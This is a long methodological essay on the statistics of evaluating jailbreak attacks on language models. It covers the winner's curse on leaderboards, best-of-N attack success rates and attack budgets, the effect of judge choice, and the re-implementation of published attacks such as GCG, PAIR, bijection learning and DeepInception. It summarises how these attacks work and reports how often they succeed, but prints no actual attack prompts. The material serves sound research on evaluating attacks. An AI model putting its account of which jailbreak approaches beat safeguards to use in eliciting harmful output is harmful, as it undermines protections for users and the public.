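To estimate how much this could raise a score, Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. In the revised preprint, a summary box gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants, but the main text and an appendix give it as about 50 points for 20. These results can't both come from the same simulation, since more variants can't produce a smaller gain. By the multiples in the table above, the first requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. The published abstract and the conference slides give no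 figure, though the slides still include a related simulation of two competing providers. The 50-point figure is better supported because the appendix explains it, and the box is probably left over from an earlier draft.

They also ran a real experiment in March 2025, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

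Arena's operators published a reply disputing much of this. They objected that the simulation drew numbers from normal distributions with an arbitrary variance, which determined the result. Their own simulation, which started from real Arena votes, put the bias at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. They added that the bias shrinks toward zero as new visitors keep voting after a model's release. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the original simulation had confused chance with real differences between variants, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. They also pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlapped.

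#### What survives

The operators are right about the size of the bias. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate that the noise in a score is 6.34 points with 3,000 votes. They give a bias of 17.7 points for the best of 50 identical variants, but their formula is an upper bound, and the exact expectation is about 14.3. That is close to the operators' 11 and far below 100. The best of Meta's 27 variants would have gained about 13 points from chance alone if each had 3,000 votes, or 22 with 1,000.

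The larger figures depend on variants whose true scores differ. In one appendix example, the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the best of 50 variants gains about 56. The appendix counts all of this gain as bias. But if true scores and noise are both normally distributed, noise accounts for the same share of the winner's lead as of the total variance, which here is $6.34^2/(20^2 + 6.34^2)$, or about 9%. By the exact calculation, the winner would lead the average variant by about 47 points, of which about 4 are luck and 43 are a real advantage, at least with Arena's voters. The winner's score is therefore overstated by less than it would be if the variants were identical.

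That doesn't make the comparison between companies fair. A company that tests 27 variants and publishes one can outrank a company that tests only one but has better models on average, as the two-provider simulation showed. Someone choosing a model to use may not care, since the released variant is that good with Arena's voters. It matters much more to someone who wants to know which company has the better training method. A red-teaming paper has the same problem if it tunes 50 variants of a new attack and runs each rival attack only once. The winning variant may be stronger, but the extra tuning could explain its lead just as well as the new idea could.

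The intervals do overlap, but that doesn't refute the criticism. The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B were identical, so the 17-point gap between their scores had to be chance, and it is well within what their intervals of roughly 20 points either side allow. A company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. The intervals for the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B also overlap slightly, but overlap is a poor test of whether two scores differ. The gap of 38 points has a standard error of about 17 and a p-value of about 0.03, which is moderate evidence of a real difference.

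Fresh votes reduce the bias, but how quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. If Arena scored a released model only on votes cast after its release, the bias would vanish at once. If it pools old and new votes, a bias of 14 points after 3,000 votes is still about 9 after 2,000 more. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, still lets companies test several variants. Arena now marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in, but the policy doesn't specify how many.

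If a variant tops a red-teaming benchmark with a fixed set of objectives by luck, its inflated score stays there until someone runs the attack on new objectives, because the benchmark receives no new votes that could correct it.

### Rankings without private testing

Because of the winner's curse, the top score in a table tends to be too high even if every competitor submits once and nobody hides results, since sorting the table is a form of selection. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 language model benchmarks were inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven of them. Scores at the bottom of a table tend to be too low for the same reason.

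One of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 software engineering tasks. In the snapshot that Xu and colleagues used, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, a score they estimated was inflated by 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than that. When they repeatedly redrew the tasks at random and ranked the models again, each of the two leaders came first only about 30% of the time, and the third-placed model did so 26% of the time. They put 13 models in a leading group whose order the data could not determine.

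The bound $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$ would allow 5.8 points of inflation here, more than six times the estimate. As with Orcetra, the competitors share their test items. Most of the 173 models are also too weak to reach first place by luck, so they increase $K$ without adding much to the bias.

### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to run the winner again on objectives that nobody used to choose it. Its luck on the first set doesn't affect its results on the second, so the new score is unbiased. In the example with 20 equally good variants, the winner averages 59% on the first 100 objectives and 50% on the next 100. The check adds only 100 runs to the 2,000 used in the search (one for each variant on each objective). Any rival should also run on the new objectives, so that both attacks are tested on the same set.

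Two shortcuts lose much of the benefit of retesting. Averaging the old and new scores gives about 55%, which keeps half of the bias. Rerunning the winner on the same objectives with new random seeds removes the luck that came from the seeds, but not the luck that came from the choice of objectives. FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks avoids part of the problem by retesting promising variants on new objectives, but its final stage presumably reuses the objectives from earlier stages, so luck in screening may still inflate the result slightly.

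If new objectives aren't available, researchers can shrink the scores toward their average. Let $\bar{x}$ be the average score of all the variants, $v$ the variance of those scores and $s^2$ the variance that noise alone would produce. The corrected score for variant $k$ is

$$\hat{\mu}_k = \bar{x} + \left(1 - \frac{s^2}{v}\right)(x_k - \bar{x}).$$

Suppose 20 variants average 50% and their scores have a standard deviation of 7 points, where noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 5. Because variances add, the true rates have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The shrinkage factor is $1 - 25/49 \approx 0.49$, so a top score of 63% shrinks to about 56%. If the scores vary no more than they would from noise alone, the factor is zero and the best estimate for every variant is the average.

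Shrinkage usually works well for a group of similar variants, but it relies on the true rates being roughly normally distributed. If one attack is far better than 19 mediocre ones, the formula will pull its score down too much. When the variants share objectives, $s^2$ should include only the noise that differs between them, or the correction will again be too strong.

Xu and colleagues use a different method that makes no assumption about the distribution of true scores. They draw a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They repeat this 5,000 times, average the results and rescale the average to the size of the full benchmark. Each sample has about 270 tasks, compared with 500 in the benchmark, because full-size samples can mislead when several models are nearly tied.

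To check the method, they split each of the 14 benchmarks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The uncorrected winning score was off by an average of 2.38 points, and the corrected score by 0.73. Part of the 2.38-point error comes from using only half the tasks, which makes scores noisier. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction reduced the bias from 1.41 points to 0.21.

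*Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for randomized experiments, found that the best correction depends on the size of the effects and on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's true value or to make a good decision.

Shrinkage and resampling both need the results of every variant, so readers can't use them when a paper reports only its best attack. Zhang and Zhao therefore recommend that researchers at least report how many candidates they tried. With that number and the size of the test set, a reader can calculate $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$ and compare it with the claimed lead. For the best of 20 variants on 100 objectives, with an ASR near 50%, the result is about 12 points. This usually overestimates the bias by a lot because the variants share objectives, but selection alone could still account for a lead of 5 points over a rival that ran only once.

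## Repeated attempts by the attacker and by the researcher

Someone who wants a forbidden answer can ask for it 20 times and needs only one attempt to work. A researcher can also test 20 attacks and report only the best score, but part of that score is luck.

In the earlier example, the best of 20 equally good variants scored about 59%, although its true rate was 50%. If the variants succeed independently, an attacker who tries all 20 on each objective will succeed on practically every objective, since the chance that all 20 fail is about one in a million. That score of nearly 100% isn't inflated, because the attacker would do as well on new objectives, though with 20 times the effort of trying one variant.

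The difference is where the calculation takes the maximum. Let $s_{ik}$ be 1 if variant $k$ succeeds on objective $i$ and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Attacker: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k s_{ik} \qquad\qquad \text{Researcher: } \max_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ik}$$

The attacker's score is the average, across objectives, of the best result on each. It is an ordinary success rate in which each trial consists of 20 attempts, so the usual standard error applies. The researcher's score is the highest of several averages, so it is biased upward by the winner's curse.

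### Why a success rate needs a budget

If each attempt on an objective succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. The table gives other cases.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
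| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

An ASR of 40% could therefore come from a fairly strong attack with one attempt per objective or a very weak one with 50. The average ASR with one attempt isn't enough to calculate the ASR with 50, because objectives differ in difficulty. Suppose two models both have an ASR of 10% with one attempt. If every objective has a 10% chance on the first model, 50 attempts will break 99.5% of them. If a tenth of the objectives always succeed on the second model and the rest never do, its ASR will stay at 10%. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, therefore reports the share of scenarios with at least one unsafe run in $k$ separately from the single-run rate.

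The ranking of two attacks can also depend on the number of attempts allowed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack that makes random changes to a request's text with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write attack prompts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM led with one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led by 93% to 75% with 1,000.

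*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a larger reversal on 50 requests to the open model Vicuna 7B. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, scored 32% with one response. When both could use at most five responses, the rewriting attack scored 16% and DeepInception scored 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

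### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, defined by what counts as success, the population of harmful requests, and the attacker's resources and information. Two ASRs are meaningfully comparable if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and if each ASR validly measures its own probability. The paper's analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however large the sample.

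Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Generation Exploitation, a 2023 attack that keeps the request the same and varies the settings that control how the target samples its words. Huang and colleagues, who created the attack, reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. They sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 optimization steps on each request and then generated a single response. Because the 58-point gap is between a best-of-392 score and a one-attempt score, it can't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring GCG on the best of 392 prompts from its own search.

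Giving each attack the same number of responses would not equalize their computing power. GCG had few responses, but its search used a lot of computing power. A paper that compares attacks should probably report both quantities for each attack.

To find out what had produced the 89%, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of the original 100 requests under each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings and rose only at the highest temperatures. But the best-of-49 rate climbed steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

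Requests with the same average success rate per attempt can produce very different ASRs over repeated attempts. In a hypothetical example, one pair of requests has success rates of 40% and 0%, and another has rates of 37% and 3%. Both pairs average 20%, but over 49 attempts the first has an expected ASR of 50% and the second about 89%.

Most of Generation Exploitation's advantage on the 13B model therefore came from repeated sampling at settings that make responses more varied. With one response each, GCG may have done better on that model, at 31% against 20%, though the two figures come from different experiments. On the 7B version, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings themselves mattered more.

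The same paper criticizes comparisons between categories of harm. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about crime, the reason may be that the benchmark's adult-content requests are milder. A comparison would be meaningful if both sets of requests represented what users send.

### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone can raise an ASR this much, researchers should compare an attack that uses 50 attempts with 50 attempts at the original request. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on eight models, giving the attacks about 50 attempts per request but trying each unmodified request only once. With that single attempt, the unmodified requests had an ASR of 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat.

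Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to that model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one of the 50 responses counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the original study scored 88% on this model, and most others scored below 60%.

The 83% and the 88% aren't directly comparable because different judges produced them. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most responses, but even rare errors accumulate when one success in 50 attempts is enough to count. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses would record a success on 39.5% of objectives after 50 failed attempts, if its errors are independent. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high and can produce incoherent text that a judge may misclassify.

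Many of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. Easy requests therefore raised both the 83% and the attacks' scores. The experiment leaves open how much, if anything, most of the attacks add to repetition, because the original study never measured that.

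Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test under more ordinary conditions, sending 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, the ASR had been 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% under a rule that checks for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model. One of the researchers also read the responses and estimated the ASR at about 42%, using personal judgment rather than fixed criteria. Repetition therefore does raise the ASR for this old and fairly small model, but the higher figures are probably overestimates.

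Repetition is a weaker baseline on some other models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack based on random changes and compared it with repeating the original request, using 500 attempts for each. On three commercial models from 2024, the attack's ASR was between 24% and 68%, or 3.5 to 22 times the baseline, which implies a baseline of only about 3% to 19%. These figures are also less vulnerable to judge errors because the researchers read every response their classifier flagged.

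The baseline has to be measured for each target because no general figure is adequate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend measuring it with the same generation settings and number of responses as the attack, and reporting the single-attempt rate alongside it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest the random-change attack as a stronger alternative.

### Predicting success at large budgets

Running thousands of attempts on every objective is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR after $N$ attempts roughly followed a power law, $-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$. They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the ASR after the full 7,200 or 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and tended to be too low where the final ASR was high.

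Feng and colleagues derive a similar law from two assumptions. Each objective has its own fixed success rate $\theta$, and attempts on it are independent. Across objectives, these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of objectives still unbroken after $N$ attempts is then the average of $(1-\theta)^N$, which for large $N$ is approximately

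$$1 - \text{ASR}_N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to other numbers. A small $\alpha$ means that many objectives have success rates close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. This explains the reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, so making ten times as many attempts removes about 57% of the remaining failures for the first attack and 31% for the second.

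To make a prediction, the researchers run $n$ attempts on each objective, estimate $\alpha$ from the numbers of successes, and scale up from the ASR they observed:

$$1-\text{ASR}_N \approx (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 20% of objectives are unbroken after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.5, about 6% should still be unbroken after 1,000. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) had already fitted success counts in a similar way.

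The simpler alternative, putting each objective's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^N$, treats an objective with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. An objective with a true success rate of 0.5% would have no successes in 100 attempts about 61% of the time, yet 1,000 attempts would almost certainly break it.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 real attempts per request in each of the 12 combinations, so they could check predictions against actual results. When the method used 100 attempts to predict the results of 1,000, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The largest error was about 6 points, and 9 of the 12 predictions were too low. The Beta distribution passed the paper's test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations.

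The basic model also implies that every objective will eventually break. If a filter blocks some objectives completely, the ASR will level off below 100%. Feng and colleagues extend the model to include a separate share of unbreakable objectives, but with 100 attempts it is hard to distinguish a success rate of zero from a rate of one in 10,000.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law itself and proposes a model in which the exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts. The experiments used a different attack, which adds random noise to the target's internal representation of the request. Biroli fitted the model to data from up to 100 attempts on two small Qwen models and tested it on up to 10,000. The predicted share of requests still unbroken was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta method.

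The improvement matters less for a headline ASR than for predicting how long the hardest requests will remain unbroken. If 2% of requests remain unbroken, a twofold error in that share changes the ASR by only one or two percentage points. Predictions about the hardest requests are more sensitive, but a benchmark contains few such requests. Biroli found that once nearly all 400 requests had been broken, the shape of the curve depended on the single hardest one.

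Both methods predict a judge's verdicts, which may differ greatly from actual harm. In a blind check of 500 responses from one of the models, only 14% of the successes recorded by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a second judge. The predictions were about as accurate for the second judge's verdicts as for the first's. Neither method covers attacks that learn from earlier responses, because the attempts in such attacks aren't independent.

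### Deciding the hard cases

A maximum belongs in a score if someone could repeat the selection on a new objective without knowing its result in advance. Generating 392 responses and keeping one that works meets this criterion, because anyone can do the same with a new objective. Picking the template that scores highest on a benchmark, then reporting its score on that same benchmark, does not meet it, because the choice depended on results for the objectives being scored, and a new objective has no results yet.

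An attack can legitimately tune itself on a test objective if an attacker could do the same for a new one. GCG meets this condition when it runs a separate search for each objective, and the whole search counts toward the budget. If an attack instead uses all 100 test objectives to find one prompt that works on as many as possible, its score on those 100 is likely to overstate its success on new objectives, where an attacker would have only the finished prompt. The same problem can affect attacks that rely on a trained model. ADV-LLM's training used HarmBench, so its HarmBench scores may overstate its success on new requests if the training and test requests overlap.

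A researcher who picks one of 20 templates after seeing the test scores can report the result honestly by either scoring the chosen template on new objectives or giving the share of objectives on which at least one of the 20 worked, with a budget of 20 attempts. Readers need to check which figure they are given, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers use "Top-1" both for success with any of several attempts and for the score of the single best template.

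A union over several attacks counts an objective as broken if any of the attacks succeeds. This is legitimate if the researcher fixed the list of attacks beforehand and adds up their budgets, but not if the researcher ran 50 attacks and kept the five that together broke the most test objectives. Similarly, a researcher can count an objective as broken if any of five random seeds succeeds, as long as the budget is counted five times, but it is not legitimate to report the whole-benchmark score of whichever seed scored highest.

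When success rate is plotted against the number of attempts, the curves for two attacks can cross. A researcher who has seen both curves can therefore choose to report the number of attempts at which the preferred attack is furthest ahead. That choice uses the test results, so the lead may shrink on new objectives. Publishing the full curves avoids this problem.

A successful attack shows that the attacker got a harmful response, but it may not show that the prompt reliably produces one. When Hughes and colleagues resent prompts that had produced a harmful response, the prompts worked again only about 20% of the time. The original successes still count, because the attacker already has the harmful responses. But only fresh responses to the same prompt can test whether it is reliable, since the first success may have been luck.

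Passing the test also requires an attacker who can recognize a success without the benchmark's judge. Generation Exploitation used a separate scoring model to choose among its 392 responses. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge choose instead, the ASR was only modestly higher. Recognizing a success is harder for a novice who requests technical instructions. If one of 392 answers is correct and the novice can't tell which, a best-of-392 score overstates what the novice has gained.

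## The choices open to researchers and how far they move a ranking

Many choices in a red-teaming study can decide the winner, including the number of attempts to report. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called such choices researcher degrees of freedom in *False-Positive Psychology*. These are decisions about what data to collect, exclude, combine and compare, and researchers rarely make all of them in advance. They wrote that researchers commonly explore several analyses and report only the ones that "worked".

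"False-Positive Psychology" (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments with no real effect, in which a single planned test would give a false positive 5% of the time. Letting the researcher choose among two outcome measures and their average raised that rate to 9.5%. Letting the researcher drop one of three conditions, with no other freedom, raised it to 12.6%. When the researcher could do both, and could also add participants and control for gender, the rate reached 60.7%.

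"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment, which found that students became almost a year and a half younger after hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" (p = 0.04). The paper's first account of the experiment mentioned 20 students and two songs. The full account had 34 students, three songs, a dozen questions and a check for significance after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

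### How a single analysis can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013) pointed out in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers who run only one analysis can still have a multiple testing problem. Let $y$ be the data, $\phi$ the analysis choices and $T$ the resulting test statistic. An analysis fixed in advance gives $T(y;\phi)$, while one chosen based on the data gives $T(y;\phi(y))$. The p-value is valid only if the researchers would have chosen the same analysis with different data.

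Suppose a new attack and an old one are equally good, and a benchmark has five equally large categories of harm. A researcher finds the category where the new attack is furthest ahead, thinks of a plausible reason for the lead, and runs one significance test there. If the categories are independent, the new attack will come out significantly ahead $1 - 0.975^5 \approx 12\%$ of the time, compared with 2.5% for a category picked beforehand.

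Someone who ran all five tests and reported only the best would also have a 12% error rate. Deliberate p-hacking means knowingly searching for a significant result and hiding the failed attempts, but the error rate depends on the procedure, not the motive. Gelman and Loken regretted the spread of the term "p-hacking" because it lets researchers who know they didn't search conclude that the criticism doesn't apply to them. Simmons and colleagues blamed ambiguity about the right analysis, combined with the wish for a significant result, rather than malice.

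Gelman and Loken added that these choices matter little when real differences are large, samples are large, and measurement error is small. Some new attacks do have very large effects, but red-teaming samples are usually small and the judges make many mistakes.

### Counting the choices in a red-teaming study

The table lists the main choices researchers make when comparing a new attack with its rivals. The options are illustrative, but a reviewer would probably accept any of them. The system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message.

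| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack settings | Three prompt templates | 3 |
| Budget | 1, 10 or 50 attempts per objective | 3 |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first apparent success, or use the whole budget and score the best response | 2 |
| Random seeds | One seed, or the average of five | 2 |
| Objectives | All of JailbreakBench, 50 requests from AdvBench, or 100 from HarmBench | 3 |
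| Targets | Open models, commercial models, or both | 3 |
| System prompt | None, or the developer's default | 2 |
| Judge and threshold | A list of refusal phrases, a classifier, or a language model with a strict or a lenient threshold | 4 |
| Effort spent on rivals | Their published scores, their default settings, or the same tuning as the new attack | 3 |

Multiplying these gives 7,776 ways to make one comparison. They share most of their data, so they provide far fewer than 7,776 independent chances of a false positive. But a researcher who ran the largest version of the study and saved every response could try 216 of them with little extra work and no new attack runs, by varying the budget, seeds, objectives, targets and judge.

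The choice of tasks can change the winner. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks, and ranked the models on every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners.

### Changing the judge

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects jailbreak results. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 requests and three judges as in their test of repetition. Of the judges, the classifier was trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and the language model, Qwen3-30B, scores how specific and convincing an answer is. The table gives each attack's average over 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models).

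| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

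Translating requests into languages with little training data ranks first under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the 50 responses that a scoring model had picked for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal phrase but didn't help with the request.

The choice of judge also changes the rest of the ranking. Persuasive prompts rank seventh when judged by refusal phrases and first when judged by the language model. Strictness alone doesn't explain the differences between judges, since the classifier scores DeepInception at 0% and the language model scores it at 37.3%.

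The language model's ranking has its own weaknesses. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the model's verdicts against human labels, and the same model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search. It gave the maximum score for all 50 requests when persuasive prompts attacked Vicuna, which seems too high to accept without reading the responses.

On average across the eight attacks, Vicuna was the easiest of the three models to break under all three judges, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. A leaderboard of models may therefore keep its order under a change of judge that would reorder a leaderboard of attacks, though three models are too few to be confident of this.

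Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that any of their differences are statistically significant, because they did not repeat the full experiment. Chance is still an implausible explanation for the gap on the translation attack, where one judge recorded 144 successes and another recorded 4 on the same 150 cases.

In their other reversal, a new budget and search structure took rewriting from 32 points ahead of DeepInception on Vicuna to 50 points behind. McNemar's test requires the verdict on each request, but the totals are enough to calculate the smallest possible $z$. Rewriting first succeeded on 32 requests and DeepInception on 16. If the two attacks never succeeded on the same request, $z$ takes its smallest value, $16/\sqrt{48} \approx 2.3$. For the later scores of 8 and 33, the same calculation gives a $z$ of at least 3.9 in DeepInception's favor. Both leads are significant at the 0.05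 level, so chance in sampling the requests probably did not cause the reversal. Chance variation in a single run of each search could still account for part of it.

### Changing the attack's settings

Most attacks have settings, and papers often report only one or a few combinations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the average ASR across all the settings tested, as a share of the best:

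$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{Best ASR} - \text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if every setting works equally well and approaches 1 if only a few work. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of objectives that at least one setting breaks:

$$\text{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} S(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of settings, $S(v)$ the objectives that setting $v$ breaks, and $\mathcal{P}$ all the objectives.

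The researchers tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt in rounds. Its nine settings combined three templates with one, two or three rounds. Bijection learning teaches the target model a cipher through examples, then writes the request in that cipher. Its 36 settings combined six cipher strengths with six different numbers of examples.

| Attack and target | Settings | Mean ASR | Best ASR | VSM | UC |
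|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 0.84 | 43% |

These results show how easily a new attack can beat an untuned rival. A new attack with an ASR of 60% on Mistral would beat PAIR in eight of the nine settings and lose in the ninth. Maple and colleagues say that papers often compare a new attack with a single configuration of each older one. Reporting a few extra settings does not fully solve this, because readers also need to know which objectives each setting broke.

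The main objection is that a real attacker would use the best setting, so the average is irrelevant. Maple and colleagues agree that the best ASR is meaningful but reply that it leaves out objectives on which only other settings succeed. This reply supports Union Coverage more than it supports the VSM, because an attacker who can find a good setting by practicing on other requests has little reason to care how badly the remaining settings do.

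#### The measure depends on the grid

The VSM also depends on which settings a researcher includes, and that choice is another degree of freedom. More rounds give PAIR a larger budget, so averaging over one, two and three rounds treats smaller budgets as weaker variants of the attack. When PAIR always runs for three rounds, the average on Mistral is 59% and the VSM falls from 0.43 to about 0.14. Most of PAIR's apparent sensitivity therefore comes from its budget rather than its templates.

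More seriously, one of the six cipher strengths in the bijection learning grid leaves all 26 letters unchanged by the paper's own definition, so the cipher does nothing. The headline 81% comes from that row. Its six settings average 66% on Mistral and have a VSM of only 0.19. The 30 settings with a working cipher average 6%, and the best reaches 28%. The gap between 81% and 16% probably reflects a weakly protected model that often answers plain requests and a small model that handles ciphers badly. The paper doesn't report a test of the unmodified requests, which would have helped to show this.

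#### Sensitivity or noise

Some differences between settings are due to chance. Each setting of bijection learning was scored on one response to each of 100 requests. At an ASR of about 66%, chance would give the scores a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The six scores with the cipher off on Mistral have a standard deviation of 13.9 points. Subtracting the variance expected from chance leaves a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the differences between those runs are much larger than random sampling of requests and responses can explain.

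That still doesn't establish that the number of examples caused the differences. As the number rises from 1 to 10, the ASR goes from 81% to 80%, 51%, 70%, 63% and 49%, so it doesn't fall steadily. The particular examples in each run may have mattered as much as how many there were. Repeating each setting with newly drawn examples would separate the two effects, since a real effect of the number of examples has to exceed the variation between repeats.

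Chance could explain the differences elsewhere in the grid. At the next weakest cipher strength, five of the six scores on Mistral lie between 12% and 15%, closer together than they would usually be by chance. There is some evidence that PAIR's templates differ. With three rounds on Mistral, they scored 53%, 55% and 69%, and a test that treats them as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.04. The same template also led on Qwen3, but if all three were equally good, the same one would lead on both models a third of the time.

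Union Coverage has a similar problem. With three rounds, the three templates broke 88% of the requests on Mistral between them, while the best single template broke 69%. Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates break different requests. But using three templates also means having three tries, and running the best template three times with new seeds might have raised coverage too.

### Re-implementing published attacks

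To compare attacks fairly, researchers have to run other people's methods, but papers rarely specify every detail. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that turns a paper into working code. One agent plans the implementation, another writes it, and a third checks it against the plan. The team re-implemented 30 attacks and ran each under conditions close to those of one result in its original paper, using a substitute judge where the original judge was unavailable or impractical.

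On average, the new ASR was 0.26 percentage points above the published one, but individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, with 14 attacks scoring higher, 14 lower and two the same. The reported average gap, ignoring direction, is 5.7 points. Three of the printed gaps don't match the scores beside them, and recalculating from the scores gives an average of 5.9.

A leaderboard depends on individual scores, and the gaps for individual attacks vary around the small average with a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the gaps were independent and roughly normal, re-implementing two attacks would reverse a published lead of 10 points about one time in five.

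A one-sided rule also raised the average. When a new version scored more than 10 points below the paper's result, a more capable agent looked for the fault and tried to repair it. Versions that scored far above the paper's result got no such review. The review covered six attacks and narrowed their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the average gap for all 30 attacks would have been between −1 and −2 points. The rule is a sensible way to find bugs and its effect is small, but it is also a choice made after seeing the results, and it moves scores upward.

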